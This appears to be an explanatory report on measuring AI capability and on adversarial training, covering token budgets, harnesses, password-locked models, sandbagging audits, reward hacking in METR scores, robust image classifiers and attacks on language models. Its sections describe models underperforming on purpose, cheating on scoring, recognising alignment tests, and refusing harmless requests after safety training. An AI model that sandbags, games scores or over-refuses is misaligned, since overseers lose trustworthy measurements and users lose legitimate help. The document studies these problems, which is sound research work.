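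By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on capture-the-flag tasks, which are small hacking exercises, were still improving at their budget of 50 million tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret because models can stop improving for different reasons. The second cybersecurity benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The curves for the oldest and newest of the five models tested were flat by 100 million tokens. The older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability. The newer model, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

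A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first. On cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that models need roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long. Estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, therefore depend on the budget. For the best models on AISI's hacking exercises, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

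To find out how newer models had improved, McFadyen and colleagues measured three things on six of the benchmarks:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. It rose with newer models on all six.
- Reliability is how often a model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. It rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.
- Efficiency is how few tokens a model writes to solve those tasks. It improved on four benchmarks but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

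These are averages, and AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Large budgets can still be affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, yet the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive under $60. A useful summary is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of three spending limits, and every attempt uses its full allowance:

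| Limit per attempt | Successes in 50 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $100 |
| $10 | 20 | $25 |
| $40 | 22 | $91 |

A business would choose the $10 limit, but a tester looking for the most the model can do would need the $40 limit, because two of the successes occurred only at that limit.

### Feedback and repeated attempts

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because the model could already check much of its work on those benchmarks by running code.

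Users can give a model this kind of feedback if they have software tests, but not if they are asking a question that nobody can answer. Even the gain without feedback was measured generously, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Scores fell on most benchmarks when the team counted only the first or the last submission. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

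A tester can also divide the same budget among several independent attempts. The second column below gives the average success rate when one attempt gets the whole budget. The third gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds when each gets a tenth of the budget.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
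| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten attempts help most on questions that a model can answer quickly in several different ways. Longer tasks need a minimum amount of work before any attempt can succeed. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt.

### The same model in three harnesses

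Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested how much the harness alone can change a score. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which a model answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), using three harnesses:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking about the next step and taking it.
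- In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. One divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and the third reviews the progress.
- In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a plan without using any tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These figures leave out runs that stopped because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness on Level 2, both with those runs counted as failures and with them left out.

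| Model | Gap with faulty runs as failures | Gap without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The fault doesn't reflect Opus's ability, so there is a good case for excluding the runs it affected. But if most of those runs were on hard questions, excluding them exaggerates the gap.

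ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects both the harness and the tools. In a statistical analysis of both levels, the two planning harnesses, which had identical tools, raised Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools could explain much of Opus's gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are better evidence that the harness itself matters. With the same tools, it answered 86.0% of Level 2 questions correctly with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater.

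No harness suited every model. Gemini got its best Level 2 result with planner-then-executor, but Haiku 4.5 got its worst Level 1 result with the same harness (22.6%). Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Without the faulty runs, this was true of the three Claude models on Level 1 but not on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap between harnesses. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off, so none of these scores is a good estimate of peak performance.

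### Standard and adapted setups on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports separate results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features, such as compaction and keeping the model's reasoning between requests.

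According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The Decoder reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

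The adapted score better indicates what GPT-6.2 Astra can do for a customer who uses OpenAI's own features, while the standard score suits comparisons between developers. A larger budget doesn't explain the difference, at least for GPT-6 Astra, because its adapted run cost less than its standard run ($19,000 versus $26,000).

Readers of research papers often can't tell which setup produced a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full texts on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Small handicaps in a setup can also compound. If nine features each kept 90% of a model's performance and acted independently, the model would reach only 39% (0.9⁹) of its full performance.

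### Testing elicitation on a hidden ability

A low score after much effort could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation failed. To tell how well a method works, testers need a model with a hidden ability that they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, which they call password-locked:

1. Take a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. Train the strong model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weaker model's answers when it doesn't.
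3. Measure its score with and without the password.
4. Try to recover the ability without using the password.

Suppose the locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. An elicitation method that raises its score to 50% has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered nearly all of a model's hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of locked problem also unlocked others, even when each kind had its own password. But examples from a weaker model left much of the ability hidden, no matter how many the team used.

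Relying on good examples is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its testers, since nobody could then write them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, and it often worked too. It did poorly when the locked model almost never produced a right answer, as in mathematics, because training then had almost no successes to reward.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards.

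Later researchers have looked for methods that don't require retraining the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the model's internal activity while it answered. They first compared this activity in locked and unlocked runs and used the difference to define a direction, along which each run has a position. For one small model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved it upwards from −28, accuracy stayed low until about +31, 61% of the way, and then jumped. Setting the position to 0, a common technique, fell short of this threshold and recovered only 26% of the hidden accuracy.

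Setting the activity to its unlocked value at a few chosen layers recovered 94–101% of performance across eleven models. But Le and colleagues got the unlocked activity by giving the models their passwords. A tester without the password would need other examples of the model performing at its best, although two to five pairs of runs were enough. The method also failed on models with a second kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activity again after each edit.

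In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. They chose the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. In four models, this recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads. It lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. The amount recovered varied by model, and the method requires runs in which the tester knows the model is trying.

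### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a game to test whether it could be detected. A red team prepared five models and password-locked two of them. Using prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity, a second team that didn't know which models were locked classified only one of the five correctly. When the second team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

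Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both locked models. Some of the honest models also improved, so a rise in score didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever held the model back. Training on tasks where the models weren't underperforming did not restore their performance on the test task.

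There is less evidence about models that nobody has trained to sandbag. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release or make its developers remove the ability being tested. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it believed the threat.

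### When scores are too high

The best score found is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. They may not be if the test is contaminated, meaning its questions or answers were in the training data or the model can find them online during the test. McFadyen and colleagues used public FrontierMath problems and warn that newer models may have trained on some of them. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps at least partly private, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

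Testers can also tune a setup to the quirks of one test, a risk Epoch AI sees in harnesses customised for each model. As with a winning prompt, they can correct for this by scoring the chosen setup again on new tasks.

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that the tester didn't intend. METR roughly halved its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 because of it. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a far larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure. If METR counted it as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. The lower figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Testers could find out by closing the loophole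 and running the task again.

### How much work can a running system handle?

Engineers also use "peak performance" to mean how much work a system can handle, which is separate from how hard a task the model can do. A model that solves difficult mathematics may run on a server that can support only a few users. The two main measures are throughput, the number of requests or tokens the system processes per second, and latency, the delay before a user gets a response. Improving one often worsens the other. For example, a server can process more requests per second by handling them in batches, but each user may then wait longer.

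Delays grow sharply as a server approaches its limit. Suppose a server handles one request at a time and takes 0.1 seconds on average, so it can process ten per second. If requests arrive at random and processing times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1 / (10 − arrivals per second) seconds.

| Arrivals per second | Average delay | 99% of requests finish within |
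|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 9 | 1 second | 4.6 seconds |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 46 seconds |

If 99% of users must get a response within two seconds, this server can accept only about 7.7 requests per second, not ten.

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, standardises this kind of load test. Its offline test makes all the inputs available at once and measures throughput. Its server test sends requests at random times and measures the highest rate at which the system still meets a delay limit. For language models, the limits cover both the wait for the first token and the time for each later one. The system must also stay close to a reference model's accuracy, so engineers cannot gain speed by making the model much worse.

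An overloaded server can make a model look less able than it is. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, some scored lower because they rejected requests or cut responses short, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. Testers who want to measure ability should record such errors separately and rerun those tasks.

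## What does training on attacks gain, and what does it cost?

In adversarial training, developers attack a model throughout its training and train it on the altered inputs. This method has produced the most robust image classifiers so far, but it takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss L(x, y) small on average over the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that

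- minimise the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over every allowed perturbation δ

The attacker alters the input to maximize the loss, and the developer trains the model to minimize that maximum. Suppose the road-sign classifier gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 95%, but an attack can cut this to 20%. With the usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, the loss is 0.05 on the original and 1.61 on the altered version. This photograph would therefore change the model very little in ordinary training, but a lot in adversarial training, which uses the altered version.

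One step of adversarial training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and search for a perturbation of each picture that raises the loss, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.
5. Discard the altered pictures and start again with a new batch, because the changed model may have different weaknesses.

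Changing the parameters in step 4 can also change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, to show that for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. In practice the search may miss the worst perturbation, so the effectiveness of the training depends on the strength of the attack it uses.

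### Nine times the computation

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured training compute in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on the batch. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients and takes about twice as much compute, so the step counts as three forward passes.

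| Part of one adversarial training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the original pictures, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, at two each | 20 |
| Outputs on the original and altered pictures, for the training loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An attack step takes two units of computation instead of three because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the parameters. The total is nine times the computation of an ordinary step. The last two parts take more computation than in ordinary training because the team used a loss called TRADES, which also penalises the model for giving different outputs on the original and altered versions of a picture. Developers can weight this penalty to favour clean or robust accuracy. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the trained model takes no more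 to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

### Records on standard image tests

The table shows the leading results on three standard image tests. The allowed change is the most an attacker may alter any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | April 2026 |
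| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | July 2026 |

The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, which ranks models by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. The ImageNet figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which uses only AutoAttack results, so a stronger attack may already have lowered them. Attacks on ImageNet are also allowed only half as much change to each image, which makes its robust accuracy look better compared with the other two datasets.

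Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, published in 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best models reached 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in October 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues set the present record of 73.71% in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists them first. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

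### Larger models and synthetic pictures

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so developers use image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record model on 300 million synthetic pictures along with real ones. Another of their models, trained on synthetic pictures alone, reached 71.7%, which would have been a record a year earlier.

One study of what limits robustness trained over 200 models of different sizes on synthetic pictures that varied in number and quality. With the poorest pictures, extra computation was best used mostly to enlarge the model, while with good pictures it was better to increase model size and the number of pictures at about the same rate. One leading model from 2023, with a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large and had trained on too few pictures. A model less than a third of its size beat it by about one percentage point with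 the same training computation.

The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the study's record model needed. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. But it is good evidence that larger models and more pictures alone won't match human performance with any realistic amount of computation.

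Data quality also matters for models without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on visible changes such as patterned masks, blur and artistic styles. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often on models with ten times as many parameters. These effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more data. DINOv2, trained on carefully selected images, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

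### Do the altered pictures fool people too?

Robust accuracy is scored against the original label, which may no longer be right after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their record-setting model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered pictures. The team judged 727 of them invalid, meaning roughly that the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label.

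If people labeled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the fitted curves. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy would rise from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 79.49% is somewhat too high, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the model's failures.

The attack doesn't explain all the human errors either. The 90.46% implies that the average person got about 64% of the 2,629 altered pictures right. Their accuracy on the originals was about 25% higher, so they must have misread at least a tenth of those too. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. The study had only three judges, all from the research team, so it is good evidence that some attacks change what a picture shows, but not a precise measure of how many.

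Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. But their experiments instead measure how many independent ways a picture can vary while a network still confidently gives it the same label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore labels as "cat" a vast number of pictures that look like static to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones gave the same label to a narrower range of pictures, though the range was still far wider than that of real photographs. This is compatible with Bartoldson and colleagues' result, since a network can label static as a cat and also fail on pictures that confuse people.

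A direct comparison between robust models and people also found a large gap. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be 50% because every choice matched exactly one of them. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3%.

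### Why robustness and accuracy might conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that a model can be accurate because it uses patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. A small example in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) shows how. Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed limit signs using two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature is +1 or −1, and its sign gives the right answer 90% of the time.
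- Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.1 for stop signs and −0.1 for speed limit signs, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature gives the right answer only 54% of the time. But for a stop sign, the 10,000 weak features add up to 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so their total is almost never negative. A classifier that uses the total has nearly 100% clean accuracy, compared with 90% for one that uses the reliable feature.

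An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can lower a stop sign's weak features from an average of +0.1 to −0.1, making them look exactly like a speed limit sign's. The classifier that uses the total then gets almost every sign wrong. The same change lowers the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.8, so the other classifier still gets 90% right.

A compromise doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose a classifier sides with the weak features in a share s of the cases where they disagree with the reliable one. Then

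- clean accuracy = 90% + 10% × s
- robust accuracy = 90% − 90% × s

With s = 0.5, clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 45%. Each extra point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by nine points.

Real pictures may not be like this example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two pictures from different classes differ by at least twice the allowed change. An altered picture is then at least as close to its own class as to any other, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class can't go wrong. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the attack makes one class look like the other. The pictures that fooled both people and the record model suggest that a few CIFAR-10 pictures may not meet it either at a limit of 8. Most pictures seem to meet it, and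 if they do, any conflict between accuracy and robustness would come from limited data or poor training. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier from a limited number of training examples.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) partly reconciles the two positions. For a class of simple models, it attributes the trade-off entirely to features that are useful but easy to reverse. If developers could replace those features with equally useful robust ones, the trade-off would disappear.

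### What VanillaBench adds to the dispute

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The third column below compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or similar design. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model of any design.

| Test and allowed change | Robust models | Average gap, similar design | Average gap, top ten against the best |
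|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per value | 98 | −7.6 points | −5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per value | 38 | −17.5 points | −21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4 per value | 30 | −8.5 points | −13.1 points |

Robust models almost always had lower clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, and the few exceptions were ahead by less than half a point. An unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy could explain this pattern, but the early models had not reached a fixed trade-off, because both accuracies have since risen. Between Mądry and colleagues' model and the present CIFAR-10 record, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. Much of the early loss in clean accuracy must therefore have come from the data, the training or the size of the models.

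Results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that present losses in clean accuracy may be avoidable. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

Training on attacks still reduces clean accuracy, and the reduction grows with the allowed change. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network design trained on CIFAR-10 with the paper's own method had a clean accuracy of 89.0% at a limit of 2, 85.7% at 4, 79.8% at 8 and 71.1% at 12. These results fit both explanations, because larger changes can reverse more features but also make training harder.

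The gaps in VanillaBench are rough estimates. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel had to use a similar design because nobody had published an ordinary result for the same design. Using only exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and leaves the others almost unchanged. Some robust models also had millions of synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, and many of the ordinary ImageNet results come from older training methods. Both differences make the gap look smaller than it is. A better test would train the same network on the same images with and without attacks, then add more images to see whether the gap closes. Present evidence suggests that better data and training can remove much of the gap, but nobody has shown that they can remove all of it.

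### Protection against the wrong change

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kind of change that the training attack makes. In the road-sign example, the classifier that uses the reliable feature withstands an attacker who changes every feature by 0.2. But an attacker who may instead change the features by a total Euclidean distance of 2 can move the reliable feature from 1 to −1, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to zero. Spreading the same distance over the weak features would lower their total only from 1,000 to 800, so the classifier that uses them, which failed against the first attacker, would get nearly every sign right. Training against either attacker would therefore push a model towards the features that the other can reverse.

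Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier withstood attacks that could change every pixel by a limited amount, but not the Square Attack when the limit was on the Euclidean size of the whole change. Talluri reports that leading models were 23.5 points less robust to the worst kind of change than to several kinds on average. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with patterned masks. The networks then handled masks of other shapes but not masks in new colours.

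Developers can train on several kinds of attack together, but the computation required rises quickly. Running three ten-step attacks on each picture would raise the computation per training step from 27 forward passes to at least 67, about 22 times that of an ordinary step. The model could still fail on a kind of change that developers left out of training.

### Overfitting to attacks and test suites

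A model can also learn to resist only the attack used to train it. Adversarial training takes much less compute when the one-step fast gradient sign method replaces the ten-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained this way at a perturbation limit of 8 resisted the one-step attack but had 0% robust accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 84.89%.

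Training on attacks for too long can also make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose robust accuracy on test pictures peaked just after the developers first reduced the size of its training steps, then fell as training continued. Developers can stop near the peak, but they need to find it with a separate set of pictures to avoid fitting the model to the test set.

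Researchers can overfit too, by keeping design changes that raise a benchmark score. MeanSparse is an extra step that removes small variations in a finished network's internal values. RobustBench lists three CIFAR networks with and without it:

| Network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Strongest known attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
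| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to help all three networks under AutoAttack. But it disrupts the gradient, and once attackers corrected for this, all three scored lower than they had under AutoAttack without MeanSparse. VanillaBench uses the AutoAttack scores, so it still ranks a MeanSparse model first on CIFAR-10. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, which is a reason to distrust its score of 62.12%.

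### Training language models to resist attacks

Developers of language models use a similar loop, with prompts in place of pictures. People or other models search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The developers then train it to give a better reply, such as a refusal or an answer that ignores instructions hidden in a web page, and search again. This search has no simple equivalent of ten gradient steps, so finding each attack can take hundreds of queries. Developers therefore usually collect attacks in rounds instead of running a new search at every training step.

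The gains from training on attacks can be large but depend on the attacker, as they did for KataGo. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against three defences that trained language models on known attacks. Talluri cites an attack that raised the success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50% by changing the objective its search maximised. More recent training seems to have done better, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest attacker on 66 of 100 tasks. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, although they benefited more than smaller ones from extra resources for defence.

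Training on attacks can make a language model refuse legitimate requests, much as it can lower a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. If every training example pairs a suspicious prompt with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anything that resembles one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model trained to ignore hidden instructions may also ignore an email that the user has asked it to act on. Developers try to prevent this by adding examples that pair harmless requests resembling attacks with helpful answers.

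Even a small increase in the rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and training raises the model's refusal rate for them from 90% to 99%. If it also raises the refusal rate for legitimate requests from 0.5% to 2%, the model refuses 90 more harmful requests and about 15,000 more legitimate ones.

Recent tests include clear cases of harmless requests being refused or blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many harmless mathematics problems whose text had been scrambled, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts in a test of the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. Both tests used strange text that could pass for a disguised attack, so they don't show how often ordinary users are refused by mistake. They also can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other safety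 training or filters. To measure that effect, developers would have to compare the same model before and after adversarial training, on both attacks and harmless requests that resemble them.

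## Can adversarial training tasks make a model more capable?

Training on attacks usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, but some researchers have used similar methods to improve results on ordinary tasks. They trained image classifiers on a mix of clean and attacked pictures, trained language models on examples that people wrote to fool them, and had one model write tasks for another. Some of these methods work, but the adversarially trained model often also gets more training, so the most useful comparisons hold the amount of training fixed.

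### AdvProp: separate statistics for clean and attacked pictures

In earlier work, adding attacked pictures to the ImageNet training set had lowered accuracy on clean ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each of a network's internal values using its average and spread across the current batch of pictures. Suppose one internal value averages 2 on clean pictures and 6 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 4. Subtracting 4 leaves the clean pictures averaging −2 and the attacked ones averaging +2, so neither group is centred on zero.

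Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate normalisation statistics for the two groups. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures.
2. Attack the network to make an altered copy of each picture, using the statistics for attacked pictures.
3. Calculate the loss on the clean pictures with the clean statistics, and on the altered ones with the attacked statistics.
4. Add the two losses and change the shared parameters to reduce the total.

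After training, the developers discard the statistics for attacked images. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images after training with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 out of 255.

| Network | Clean pictures only | Mixed, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
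| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The ResNet results fit the explanation well, since separate statistics turned a loss into a small gain. But on EfficientNet-B7, plain mixing already helped, and separate statistics added only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks can handle both kinds of picture together, and that earlier researchers had used attacks that were too strong. Size can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-200 still lost accuracy from plain mixing. EfficientNet-B0 gained from AdvProp only with weaker attacks, reaching 77.6% with a limit of 1.

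The gains were larger on difficult pictures. AdvProp cut EfficientNet-B7's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 59.4% to 52.9%. It raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. AdvProp's advantage over plain mixing was also clearer on these two datasets, where plain mixing reached 56.0% and 40.4%.

These comparisons don't hold computation fixed. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast AdvProp* that AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training, with five passes for the attack, one for the attacked pictures and one for the clean ones. In their runs, AdvProp raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. When they cut its training from 105 rounds through the data to 15, to match the computation of ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8%. They then designed a version that attacks only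 a small share of the pictures, in a single step, and reuses the attack's calculations to update the network. With the same computation as ordinary training, it reached 76.5%.

With computation held equal, the benefit on ordinary photographs was 0.3 points. This gain is small but probably not due to chance, since D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.1 points among retrained copies of ResNet-50.

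### Examples that people write to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a person can answer but the current model gets wrong. Developers train the model on these examples and then ask people to fool the new version.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each writer received a text and a target label, and had to write a statement with that label that the model would misjudge. For example, a text might say that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1990. If the target label was "supports", the writer could write "The bridge was in use for over half a century", which a model that is poor at arithmetic might misjudge. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) gives the size of each round's training set, and *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural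 Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes the third round's models.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of texts | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 |
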